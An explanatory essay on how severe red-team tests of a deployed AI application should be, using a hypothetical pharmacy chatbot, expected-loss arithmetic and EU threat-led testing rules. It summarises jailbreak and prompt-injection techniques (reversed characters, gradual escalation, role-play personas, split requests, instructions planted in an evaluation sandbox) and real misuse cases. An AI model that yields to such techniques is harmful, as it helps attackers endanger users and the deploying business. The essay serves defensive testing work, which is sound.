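# Severity caps in red-team testing: how severe the tests of a deployed AI application should be

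## What a red-team probe is and how its severity is measured

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a hostile person does. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the practice from the armed forces through computer security to artificial intelligence (AI), where companies now use it to test chatbots and similar products. The Technology Coalition, an alliance of technology companies, defines red teaming in its guide *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) as structured adversarial testing that aims to identify how a system might fail, how people might misuse it and what harm might result.

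Anyone planning a red-team test must decide how serious its requests may be. This limit is called a severity cap. A tester could ask a chat assistant for a rude joke or for help with a murder. These requests reveal different things about the assistant and have very different consequences if it complies. Planners need to know what "severity" measures before they can set a cap, and in practice people use the word for at least four different things.

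### Probes, judges and success rates

A probe is a single test input, conversation or task that a tester sends to the system under test. Promptfoo, which makes an open-source testing tool, describes the usual steps for testing large language models (LLMs), which produce text, in its guide *LLM red teaming*. The tester picks a malicious intent, wraps it in a prompt meant to get past the system's defences, sends it and evaluates the response. Software can do most of this. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026), an automated set-up typically has a model that produces the attacks, a model that judges the answers, and the application under attack.

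The judge is the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as a failure. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?*. The judge was a classifier (a program that sorts text into harmful and harmless) in 39 papers, a language model with written instructions in 35, a simple search for refusal phrases in 14, and human annotators in 13. Many papers combined several methods. Different judges can reach different verdicts on the same answer.

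Most of these papers (66 of the 76) condense the verdicts into an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out the arithmetic. The tester starts from a base prompt P, which is the plain harmful request, and may then transform it, for instance by adding a suffix or putting it into code. The system returns a response R. The judge J compares the response with the base prompt and gives a 1 if the attack succeeded and a 0 if it did not. With n base prompts and one response to each,

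ASR = (1/n) × [J(R₁; P₁) + J(R₂; P₂) + … + J(Rₙ; Pₙ)].

A tester who sends 200 probes and obtains the forbidden result from 14 of them therefore reports a rate of 7%.

This formula doesn't measure how bad the 14 results were, and all of them could be rude jokes. Chouldechova and colleagues point to an earlier study of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) in which one of the 160 supposedly harmful requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps. In some categories of that study, judges scored between 80% and 94% of the undisguised requests as successful attacks, but the requests themselves are less alarming than those rates suggest. For this reason, the Technology Coalition advises readers to interpret counts of failures in light of the severity of the outputs. The rate also hardly matters for some purposes. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, for example, treats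 the work as exploration, in which a single failure is enough to prove that the failure is possible.

### The application and the model beneath it

A deployed application is a product that runs on an AI model and adds its own instructions, filters, data and tools. For example, a pharmacy chain might build a chat assistant on a language model from an outside supplier. The chain would add standing instructions on what the assistant may discuss, access to customers' prescription records, a filter on incoming and outgoing text, and tools for ordering repeat prescriptions and booking vaccinations.

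A test of the supplier's model alone can show whether it will write hate speech or repeat personal data from its training material. Other weaknesses appear only once the pharmacy has connected the model to its documents, records and tools. Promptfoo lists several: hostile instructions hidden in a document that the application retrieves, leaks of personal data from records it can look up, abuse of its tools, and use of the assistant for purposes the owner didn't intend. In one of its examples, a Chevrolet dealer's customer-service chatbot agreed to sell a man a 2024 Tahoe for $1. That reply would be harmless from a bare model in a laboratory, but it was a failure from a chatbot serving a dealer's customers.

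The severity of a request also depends on what the application can access. A bare model asked which medicines a particular neighbour takes most likely has nothing to reveal, but a truthful answer from an assistant with access to prescription records does real harm.

Success rates also depend on the application's whole configuration. A developer on Microsoft's community blog attacked the same document-search application running on three models and got success rates of 0%, 2% and 12.5%. The model with the 0% result ran behind Microsoft's hosted content filter, which caught many of the attacks. The test was small, and the developer expected that model to do equally well without the filter, so the result does not show how much the filter contributed. Majumdar and colleagues complain that current practice focuses on individual models and overlooks the systems around them. Promptfoo recommends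 testing end to end in an environment that closely resembles the live one.

### Four things that "severity" can mean

Request severity is how much harm would follow if the system fully provided what the probe asks for. Output severity is how harmful the system's actual answer is. The two often differ. Wan and colleagues describe a model that met a request for fake news with an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and a note that the story was false, which could hardly have deceived anyone. An output can also be more severe than the request, as when a parent asks the pharmacy assistant in good faith how much medicine to give a child and the assistant answers with a dose that could kill. Promptfoo offers pharmacy tests for dosage errors of this kind, and a test plan that limits only the severity of requests would not limit the severity of such outputs.

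Action severity is how much damage an AI agent's action could do outside the conversation, where an agent is a system that carries out tasks with tools. If the pharmacy assistant wrongly cancels an order, the customer may lose a tube of hand cream or a month's insulin. The confirmation message could be the same in either case, so a judge who sees only the text would miss the difference. Microsoft (2025) extended its automated testing tool to cover agents' prohibited and high-risk actions and their handling of sensitive data.

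Attack strength is the skill, effort and number of attempts behind a probe, regardless of how severe the request is. Testing tools already separate attack strength from the request. Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent takes a request from a set of "attack objectives" and then applies an "attack strategy" to it. In the documentation's example, the model refuses a plain question about how to loot a bank but can be tricked into answering if the question's characters are reversed. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* makes the same division between "plugins", which generate the harmful content, and "strategies", which deliver it to the target.

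Repeating a request also makes an attack stronger, without making the request more severe. If a request succeeds with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of p = 0.01 and K = 392, the number of responses that one published attack collected for every request, which makes the chance about 98%. They also sent the 160 requests from the jailbreak study, undisguised, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model, and sampled 50 responses to each. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The original study, which sampled one response per request, reported 31% for the same model. The comparison is rough because the judges and settings differed.

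A plan can therefore cap one of these quantities and leave the others free. The pharmacy's testers might make only a mild request, such as insulting verses about a rival chain, but try it with hundreds of rephrasings, ciphers and long conversations. Or they might send the most serious request they can think of just once, in plain words. Strength also matters when interpreting the result. According to NVIDIA, a harm that appears after one sentence is often more concerning than one that takes complex manipulation over many turns.

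An attack strategy can sometimes affect a probe's severity. Crescendo, one of the strategies in Microsoft's tool, gradually raises the complexity or risk of the prompts as the conversation goes on. A test plan that allows Crescendo needs to specify whether the severity cap applies to every turn or only to the opening request.

### Published scales and what they grade

Several companies publish severity scales, which are easy to use for purposes they don't fit. The best documented is probably Microsoft's scale for harmful content. It rates text and images as safe, low, medium or high in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Prejudiced views and mild depictions in fiction are rated low, graphic depictions and bullying medium, and extremist content or the endorsement of serious harm high.

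To score test answers, Microsoft uses a finer version that runs from 0 to 7, with two points to each level. The default threshold is 3, and any answer that scores above it fails. Microsoft's *Transparency Note for Azure AI Studio safety evaluations* defines the "defect rate" as the percentage of test instances that score above the chosen threshold. Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 would make every medium answer pass, with no change in the application.

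Microsoft's *Harm categories in Azure AI Content Safety* explains that the levels on this scale indicate how severe the consequences of showing the flagged content are. The resulting ratings are odd for anyone interested in what a person could do with an answer. For violent text, Microsoft rates instructions for a violent act that can result in mass harm as medium, and propaganda that glorifies terrorist killings as high. A red-team planner would probably rank them the other way round. The scale also doesn't cover actions, since Microsoft's evaluator for prohibited actions gives only a pass or a fail.

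*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) takes real-world consequences into account more directly. It still grades outputs, as negligible, low, moderate or high, but each grade combines the worst harm an answer could lead to with the likelihood of that harm. An answer that could lead to moderate harm is graded low if the harm is unlikely and high if it is very likely.

Promptfoo's *Risk Scoring* instead describes a way to rate weaknesses. Each type of vulnerability starts with an impact score of 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). The tool then adds up to 4 points for the attack success rate, up to 1.5 for how easily a human could exploit the weakness, and up to 0.5 if the attack is simple. A total of at least 4.0 out of 10 is medium, at least 7.0 is high and at least 9.0 is critical. In one worked example, a basic prompt injection (an attack that slips new instructions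 into the system's input) elicits self-harm content in 2 of 10 attempts. The score is 4.0 + 2.0 + 1.26 + 0.18 = 7.44, which is high.

The formula can put a mild problem above a grave one. Bias in hiring recommendations has a base impact of 2. If a simple attack produced it every time, the score would be 2 + 4 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 8.0, which is high. A critical type of failure that only automated tools could trigger, in one attempt out of ten, would score 4 + 1.75 = 5.75, which is medium. That ordering may well suit an engineer who must decide what to repair first. It would make no sense as a ranking of requests, because the success rate is unknown until the tester has sent the probes. (The labels also need checking: another of Promptfoo's worked examples totals 5.65 and appears as "High", against its own bands.)

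Microsoft's security team uses separate systems to classify prompt injections and harmful content. It rates a prompt injection "critical" if an attacker could use it to take another user's data without any action by that user, and "important" if the user must first click on something. It classifies harmful content as either in or out of scope for investigation, "without severity ratings".

Scales for requests are rarer. For *PluriHarms* (2026), a collection of prompts for studying human judgments of harm, researchers instructed a language model to write series of prompts, each on a single topic and ranging from benign (0.0) to a clear violation (1.0). As the scores rise, the prompts become more specific about a harmful use or more likely to strike people as morally wrong. Each scale covers only one topic, so a prompt rated 1.0 for insults does not threaten as much harm as one rated 1.0 for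 weapons.

### A four-level scale for requests

A cap on requests needs a scale that applies across topics and ranks requests by the size of the harm. The nearest published parallel is *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a set of training data with three levels of harm. Minor harm means slight personal discomfort or a limited effect on society. Moderate harm covers noticeable damage to individuals, including death, and severe harm affects whole groups and requires a national or international response. The scale below is not prescribed by any standards body. It also ranks harm by size, but it separates limited harm to a person from that person's death, a distinction that matters a good deal when deciding what to test.

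| Level | Harm if the system fully complied | Example request to the pharmacy assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A mild breach of policy | A customer wants an insulting limerick about a rival chain |
| 2 | Limited harm to one person | A customer wants to know which medicines a neighbour collects |
| 3 | Death, serious injury or serious crime | A customer wants help with poisoning a relative |
| 4 | Many deaths or the gravest abuse | A customer wants help with making a chemical weapon |

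The same levels can describe outputs and actions, though some cases are borderline. For example, a request for help with a forged prescription could be level 2 or level 3, depending on the drug and what the customer intends to do with it.

### What a cap is, and why plans set one

A severity cap is the highest request, output or action severity that a test plan allows, either overall or for one category of harm. The term is not established, and practitioners speak instead of scope, exclusions and legal limits. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) applies a cap without using the term. It uses 875 harmful requests, mostly from published test sets, after removing five under an "explicit scope exclusion" because an automatic annotator had flagged them as child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The reasons for a cap are law, ethics, relevance, cost and containment. The Technology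 Coalition points out that law and ethics both restrict what testers may generate, possess or evaluate when the subject is child abuse. Some requests are less relevant to a product and its users, so the pharmacy might cap some categories lower than others. Thorough attacks also cost money because they use computing time, and Promptfoo says a single run can cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars. Containment matters because a successful attack might do damage outside the test. Microsoft withholds the adversarial part of its own agent tests for this reason, since it cannot yet offer a completely locked-down sandbox (an isolated environment for running them). The pharmacy would face the same problem if its testers attacked an assistant that could place real orders.

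## The case for testing at the severity of real attacks

A red-team test is supposed to show what happens when people attack a product, and it can't do that if it leaves out the worst things they attempt. If a pharmacy's testers think poisoning is too serious to try and only ask its AI application for an insulting limerick, they won't learn how it responds to a customer who wants to poison a relative. The Technology Coalition counts realism among the marks of effective red teaming and says tests should follow the ways bad actors actually misuse systems, as far as the law allows. It concedes that the legal limits on child-safety testing reduce what such tests can reveal.

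This view implies that there should be no cap below the severity that real attackers reach. It holds even if severe attacks are rare, as long as they cause a large share of the total harm.

### How rare failures can cause most of the harm

Traditional equations in computer security multiply threat by vulnerability by impact, as Guru, Moix and Klein explain in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). An expected-loss formula for a deployed application has the same three factors:

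expected loss per harmful attempt = Σ p(s) × f(s) × L(s)

The sum runs over the severity levels s. p(s) is the share of harmful attempts that are at level s, the failure rate f(s) is the share of those attempts in which the application does what the attacker wants, and L(s) is the loss from one such failure. The table applies the formula to the pharmacy assistant with invented numbers. The unit of loss is one failure at level 1, such as an insulting limerick.

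| Level | Share of attempts, p | Failure rate, f | Loss per failure, L | Expected loss, p × f × L | Expected loss if every attempt succeeded, p × L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.035 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 10 | 0.060 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 100 | 0.160 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 0.400 | 20 |

The total expected loss is 0.655 per attempt. In a year with 10,000 harmful attempts, the assistant would fail 430 times: 350 times at level 1, 60 at level 2, 16 at level 3 and 4 at level 4. The 4 failures at level 4 would cause 4,000 of the year's 6,550 units of loss, but removing them would lower the overall attack success rate only from 4.3% to 4.26%.

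Suppose the test plan caps severity at level 2. The tests then cover 90% of attackers' attempts, but those attempts account for only about 14.5% of the loss (0.095). The pharmacy could repair every fault its testers found and still face most of the loss, unless the same repairs also helped at levels 3 and 4.

With such a cap, the pharmacy also wouldn't know its failure rates at levels 3 and 4. Each rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so level 3 could add as much as 8 and level 4 as much as 20, putting the total anywhere from 0.095 to 28.095. The upper end is far-fetched, since it assumes an assistant that complies with every request for a chemical weapon, and results from milder probes may allow some inference about graver ones. But the capped test provides no direct evidence against a failure rate of 10% at both levels, which would bring the total to 2.895, more than four times the original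 figure.

A more severe level causes more of the loss whenever the loss per failure rises by a larger factor than the number of failures falls. In the example, the number of failures falls by a factor of four between levels 3 and 4 (from 16 to 4), while the loss from each rises tenfold.

### How severe real misuse gets

This matters only if attackers go beyond level 2. The best evidence that they do comes from AI developers, who can see what people ask of their products. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Nearly all of them involved ordinary commercial versions of its AI model, Claude.

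Some of these operations belong at level 4. A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in place of human engineers to develop guidance software for a rocket. The group was also working on a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours was using Claude to find out what had gone wrong. A team in Russia, probably freelancers, built software for a swarm of exploding drones. In their design, a small language model on board could choose targets, including people, and order the detonation with no human involved. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards.

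Other cases are more familiar kinds of serious crime. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for data theft and extortion, took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment-card records, and put it on a public website to press for a ransom. A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) reported earlier cases, including a large extortion operation that used Claude Code and ransomware that a criminal with only basic coding skills had made with AI and put up for sale.

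One of the 2026 cases is closer to the pharmacy's situation than missile building is, because the targets were other companies' AI products. A Russian-speaking criminal planted malicious instructions in a sandbox that an AI vendor used for automated evaluations. The attacker obtained the credentials held in the sandbox, including the vendor's access keys to several AI services, and used the stolen keys to continue the intrusion and attack others. In a follow-on campaign, the same person tried similar techniques on roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. An assistant with access to prescription records and an ordering system is a plausible target for this sort of attack. The campaign also shows that p(s) can change, since an attacker who finds a method that works will use it again elsewhere.

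These cases show that p(4) is above zero for a widely used general-purpose product. They suggest the same for f(4), because Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the Yemeni group's requests but let others through. They don't show how large either number is. Anthropic states that it chose the most notable and novel cases, which aren't typical misuse, and outsiders can't easily check its account of them. The cases in OpenAI's reports look milder. Those in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are mostly scams and covert influence operations, which spread propaganda while hiding who is behind it. According to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the people OpenAI caught were fitting AI into their existing ways of working. For example, a scam network apparently based in Cambodia wanted to make its routine more efficient and free of errors.

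Guru and colleagues come closest to a count. Using Anthropic's data, they analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine to others in the same network, was the most dangerous behaviour and among the rarest. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used AI for it, and their average score was 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group.

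These percentages should not be used as p in the formula, because they are shares of banned accounts and p is a share of attempts. The researchers picked accounts on which they had enough detail, and they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Their score also adds the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm and the actual or potential impact. They chose addition over multiplication because a product is zero when any factor is zero, and they didn't want to overlook somebody who had built working malware but hadn't yet found a victim. The score is a sensible way to decide whom to investigate, but it isn't an estimate of loss.

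### Threat-led penetration testing in finance

Banks in the European Union (EU) already face tests this realistic. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), certain financial firms must undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow, a legal news site. Testers try to break into the firm's live systems using the methods of the criminals or states most likely to attack it. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) describes how to run such a test, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) makes much of that method binding. Both cover a firm's computers, staff and procedures in general and do not focus on AI.

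The firm starts by listing the functions whose failure would do it serious damage and the systems that support them. For each system it sets at least one "flag", an objective for the testers, such as accessing confidential data. An outside intelligence company then studies who might attack the firm and how, and proposes scenarios. The test uses at least three of them. Under the ECB framework, these should come from the threats with the highest severity scores, although one may instead be based on an attack that nobody has seen yet. This is nearly the opposite of a severity cap, because the plan has to include the worst plausible attackers.

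The attack itself lasts at least twelve weeks. The firm's security staff don't know about it, because if they did, they would be more alert than usual and the test would make their defences look better than they are. The European Commission lists system crashes, interrupted services and the loss or disclosure of data as possible damage.

Several people can therefore intervene. A small control team inside the firm manages the test, and its lead is responsible for daily decisions. A test manager from a public authority follows every phase. The authority must approve the scope, the intelligence report and the plan of attack before the testers begin, and the testers report at least weekly. According to the ECB, the control team can order a temporary or complete halt at any time if it fears damage to a system. Under the binding rules, the control team lead may suspend the test in exceptional circumstances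 that endanger data, assets or critical services at the firm, at its suppliers or in the wider financial sector. As a last resort, and with the authority's agreement, the testers can continue by working openly with the defenders.

Throughout the test, testers may not destroy equipment without authorisation, alter data in an uncontrolled way or deliberately interrupt a critical function. The ECB says contracts should also rule out blackmail, threats and bribery. A tester may therefore show that he could have stopped a bank's payments, but he may not stop them. The model caps the severity of the testers' actions but not the severity of the imagined attacker's goals, and it keeps the test safe mainly through supervision.

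Lawful testers are at a disadvantage because criminals may spend months preparing and can ignore law and ethics. The framework also compensates for this. When the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to the internal network, and the testers list any such help in their report. The control team may not help by switching off a security control or handing over the flag itself. The pharmacy could likewise give its testers the assistant's standing instructions, which a patient attacker might well extract in time.

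The pharmacy could also borrow the supervision, with a named person who watches the test and can stop it. But stopping helps less here than in a bank, which can halt an intrusion before it reaches the payment system and restore what the testers changed. Once an assistant has written usable instructions for a weapon, the pharmacy can only restrict who sees them. DORA also requires such tests only of financial firms, so the pharmacy would have to find its own equivalent of the test manager. Regulators demand these tests on live systems, which is good evidence that they consider the danger manageable, but weaker evidence that the tests find faults milder ones would miss.

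### Wording, cost and guesswork

Someone might object that testers learn little from severe requests. If a tester asks the pharmacy assistant in plain words how to make a chemical weapon, it will most likely refuse, perhaps only because the words "chemical weapon" set off a filter. A hundred such refusals would show that the filter catches the phrase, but would reveal little about what happens when someone asks more cleverly.

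This is a fair complaint about plainly worded probes, but real attackers mostly don't word their requests plainly. The weapons developers in Anthropic's cases split their projects across many sessions to conceal what they were building, and the Yemeni group also hid its goals and the purpose of its software. A buyer in Moscow used Claude to procure military and civilian goods and route them around European trade controls, and each of his requests seemed mundane on its own. Guru and colleagues found something similar in their most dangerous case, a spying campaign that broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It used 30 catalogued attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors did. It differed because the attackers had an AI agent link these techniques into one operation, largely without human help.

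Severe tests therefore need realistic attack strength as well. The failure rate f(4) has to come from disguised, divided and repeated attempts, because the application will meet attempts like these. Because attempts can be divided, a plan that caps only the severity of each request could let through a long series of level 1 questions that together amount to a level 4 project. To prevent this, the cap must also apply to the whole task.

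A more practical worry is that severe probes cost more to judge. Anyone can recognise an insulting limerick, and a language model can judge thousands of them cheaply. But the pharmacy needs a toxicologist to decide whether instructions for a poison would work, and she may need an hour to do it. The Technology Coalition likewise says that evaluating outputs properly takes expertise in the subject. A team with a fixed budget can therefore afford fewer severe probes than mild ones.

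Fewer severe probes may be enough, though, because each one can remove more uncertainty. If n independent probes produce no failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 300 clean probes at level 4, that limit is 1%, and the most that level 4 could add to the expected loss falls from 20 to 0.2. At level 1, 300 probes could narrow the total by at most 0.7, even if all were clean. On these invented figures, a level 4 probe would be worth running even at twenty times the price of a level 1 probe. The calculation assumes that the judge makes no mistakes, and it holds only for attacks like those in the test, so a new jailbreak could invalidate it. Refusals are also easy to judge, so the toxicologist need only read the answers in which the assistant revealed something.

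Financial firms are usually tested only every three years because of the resources and cost involved, according to the ECB. The pharmacy could similarly run severe tests only before launch and after major changes, and mild automated tests on every new version of its assistant.

The most serious objection is that nobody knows p or L for a pharmacy assistant, and it is easy to pick values that make rare disasters dominate. Different guesses do change the result. If severe attempts are ten times rarer than in the example, so that levels 3 and 4 together make up 1% of attempts and level 1 increases to make up the difference, the cap at level 2 covers 64% of the expected loss. If the shares of attempts stay as in the example but the loss only triples from each level to the next, the cap covers about 68%.

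Neither change fully justifies the cap. With the first, 1% of the attempts would still cause more than a third of the loss. The second would make help with a poisoning only nine times as bad as an insulting limerick, which is absurd. A planner who leaves out levels 3 and 4 because they matter too little is also guessing p and L, probably without writing the guesses down. The formula at least shows which guess the decision depends on.

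A better version of this objection is that a poisoning is terrible, but the assistant probably would not have contributed to it. L should count only the loss that the failure adds. If a would-be poisoner could have found the same information in a library, the assistant's failure added nothing. Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm people cause with AI than they would have caused without it. Suppose that only one failure in a hundred at levels 3 and 4 makes any difference, so that L at those levels is a hundred times smaller. The cap at level 2 would then leave out only about 6% of the expected loss.

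For a narrow product, that might be close to the truth, and the argument for severe tests would then be much weaker. But the pharmacy can't assume it, because its assistant runs on a general-purpose model from an outside supplier, which may contain much more information about poisons than the pharmacy wanted to offer its customers. A severe probe would show whether the assistant would pass that information on in enough detail to help an attacker.

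## The case for fitting the cap to the application

The developer of the pharmacy's model has probably already tested it for help with weapons, cyberattacks and other grave harms, as large AI developers usually do. Many publish the results in a system card, a document that describes the model and its tests. If the pharmacy runs the model unaltered, testing whether it will help make a chemical weapon mostly repeats the developer's work. But only the pharmacy can test what the model does with access to its prescription records and ordering system. On this view, the severity of a test should depend on the application's users, data, tools and powers.

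Microsoft's red team, which had tested more than 100 generative AI products by October 2024, plans its work in much this way. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw on that experience to advise testers to start with the damage a product could do in the real world and then work back to the attacks that could cause it. The potential damage depends on what the system can do and where people use it. A small model probably has only rudimentary knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, so testers may not need to assess it for that risk. The same model could help a novelist with a plot or summarise patient records for a hospital, where its mistakes would matter far more.

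The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also allows organisations to tailor their measurements of generative AI risks, because these risks vary with the model, the system and the use case. Organisations may spend more on the risks that are more severe or more likely, but NIST does not say that a deployer (the organisation that puts an application into use) can skip the most severe tests.

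### What the developer tests and what the deployer adds

Either party can lead a red-team exercise, as the UK communications regulator notes in Ofcom's *Red Teaming for Gen AI Harms*. A sensible division of the work appears in OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), from a non-profit foundation for software security. The guide has four phases:

- The model phase examines the model in isolation.
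- The implementation phase covers the standing instructions, filters and retrieved documents around it.
- The system phase covers the other software and its suppliers.
- The runtime phase looks at how people and other programs use the outputs.

OWASP's model phase of testing covers hate speech, extremist content, controls against CSAM and help with cyberattacks. OWASP doesn't assign the phases to particular companies, but the model's developer is clearly best placed to carry out this one.

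One reason to fit the cap to the application is that some severe tests require expertise. Only specialists can accurately judge answers about CBRN weapons, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, and a large developer can hire them more easily than a pharmacy can. The developer can also test the model without its safeguards, which shows how much the model could reveal if the safeguards failed.

Fitting the cap to the application also reduces duplicate testing. Suppose a thousand businesses build on the same model, and each sends it 300 probes about chemical weapons. Together they would send 300,000 probes that measure nearly the same thing, and each business would have less money left to test its own data and tools.

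Those additions can create serious weaknesses. In one Microsoft operation, testers used instructions in a little-used language to get an application to reveal its internal functions. They then planted instructions that made it write a script to run those functions, and used the script to extract users' private data. No test of the bare model could have found this, because the bare model had no such functions or data. In another case, an attacker could have used a specially made video file to reach internal systems through an outdated video-processing component. OWASP describes attacks on Microsoft's Copilot, presented at a security conference in 2024, that mostly exploited loose search permissions rather than the model itself.

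OWASP has since released a longer manual, which was open for public comment in July 2026. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to it, the manual also covers whether an attacker can corrupt an agent's memory or tools so that the damage outlasts a single chat. The pharmacy would have to test this itself if its assistant remembered customers between visits.

Some of the worst failures involve no attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it. Most of the pharmacy's customers will mean no harm, and some will act on a wrong dose because it came from a pharmacy. A developer can't check those doses against the pharmacy's own leaflets and stock.

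### Setting a cap for each kind of harm

No single guide prescribes a way to turn all this into caps, but their advice fits together into a procedure with four steps.

**Listing the harms.** NIST names twelve risks of generative AI, including CBRN information, self-harm, leaks of private data and intimate images of adults made without their consent. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), has a shorter list: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. IMDA suggests either rating every risk in a broad framework or starting from what matters to the deployer and the people affected. The first method gives more assurance when the stakes are high, and the second is quicker.

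IMDA gives the example of a medical chatbot that summarises patients' histories and advises on how urgently they need care. The main concerns are inaccuracy and bias. IMDA thinks data leakage may matter less because only staff can use the chatbot. If the hospital opened it to patients, data leakage would become a greater concern, even if the model and records stayed the same.

**Only the loss that a failure adds should count, as in the expected-loss formula.** An attacker who wants a chemical weapon can already use the supplier's own chatbot, so he gains no knowledge by going through the pharmacy's assistant if it runs on the same unaltered model. A failure that exposes prescription records does add loss, because an outsider normally has no other way to get them.

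The comparison should cover anonymity as well as knowledge. Someone who misuses the supplier's own chatbot may need an account, which the supplier can ban. The same person could use the pharmacy's chat window without logging in, and the supplier might not be able to distinguish those requests from the pharmacy's ordinary traffic. If so, the application adds anonymity, and the pharmacy needs either its own monitoring or a higher cap.

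Each category should have its own cap, set at the worst harm to which the application makes a real contribution. IMDA lists features that make a failure more severe: a high-stakes subject, vulnerable users such as minors, access from outside the organisation, and connections to other systems. A failure is more likely if nobody reviews the outputs, if users can type anything they like, or if the model has been fine-tuned (trained further on new data). A planner can work through these features one category at a time.

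The written record of the cap should identify the evidence the pharmacy relies on for severities above the cap. The pharmacy needs a test result for this kind of harm, on the version of the model it uses, with roughly the same safeguards in place. A supplier's statement that it takes safety seriously is not enough. If no such test result exists, the pharmacy has to test more severely itself or remove the feature that creates the risk.

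### The pharmacy assistant

The table applies these steps to the pharmacy, using the four-level scale for requests, outputs and actions. It assumes that the supplier's model is unaltered and that the supplier has published relevant tests.

| Harm | What the assistant adds | Cap | Evidence for anything graver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdose, self-harm and poisoning | Advice under a trusted name and a way to order medicines | Level 3 | None needed, since mass poisoning counts as a weapon |
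| Disclosure of prescription records | Access that outsiders lack | Level 3 | None available, so the pharmacy covers the full range |
| Wrong or malicious orders | The power to change a customer's supply | Level 3, on a copy of the ordering system | None available, so the pharmacy covers the full range |
| Insults and hate | The chain's name on the text | Level 2 | The supplier's tests for extremist content |
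| Mass-casualty weapons | Almost nothing | No probes | The supplier's weapons tests |

Overdose and self-harm need tests at level 3 because the subject is central to the assistant's work. The testers could play a parent who misreads a label, or a customer who mentions over several messages that he no longer wants to live and then asks about the tablets he has at home. Microsoft's red team has played similar roles with chatbots, as users who were grieving or intended to harm themselves. The team is working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that separate the possible harms by severity.

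The pass mark matters as well as the cap. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, requires 95% of responses to be safe by default. If the pharmacy applied that mark only to questions about overdoses, the assistant could pass while giving dangerous answers to one in twenty. IMDA recommends that developers fix and retest an application until it has no failures on benchmark questions about self-harm and other high-stakes topics. Even Litmus calls for an investigation after a single failure in its most serious cases.

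Refusing to answer isn't always a pass either. According to IMDA, a travel chatbot may reasonably decline to give emotional support, but the same refusal from a mental-health chatbot would be harmful. A pharmacy assistant that tells a suicidal customer it can only discuss orders reveals nothing dangerous but still handles the conversation badly. The judge's instructions need to cover refusals like this.

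The bottom row of the table is the controversial one, but a test at Changi Airport in Singapore gives it some support. The airport has a chatbot that answers travellers' questions about check-in, transit and shops. To test its defences, the airport and an outside testing company chose six categories based on user safety, public trust and the airport's reputation, including hate, illegal activities and contraband, and violence and physical harm. None of the six explicitly mentions mass-casualty weapons, although the violence category could include them. The example shows that a deployer can reasonably choose categories to suit its product, but not that the choice was safe, since nobody knows what a weapons test would have found.

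### A companion app and an image editor

The same procedure gives quite different caps for other products. For a companion app that is open to teenagers and offers conversation with an invented friend, self-harm again calls for level 3, but the tests need to be much longer. Harmful content may emerge only gradually in a conversation, so IMDA suggests measuring how many turns it takes to appear. NIST also lists emotional entanglement with an AI system as a risk, and a single question can't test for it. For younger users, IMDA points to MinorBench, a public set of unsafe or inappropriate questions that children might ask, especially at school.

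The companion app also has less reason to rely on its supplier's weapons tests. It instructs the model to play a character and stay friendly, and OWASP lists role-play and personas among the techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, so ordinary use of the app resembles an attack. The supplier's tests of a plain assistant may be a poor guide to how the model behaves after six weeks of playing a lonely teenager's best friend.

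An image editor has nearly the opposite risks. It alters photographs and writes little text, so instructions for a weapon are a minor concern. The grave risk is that someone could upload a photograph of a classmate or a former partner and use the editor to make sexual images of them. A supplier's tests do not cover this risk if they only generate images from written descriptions.

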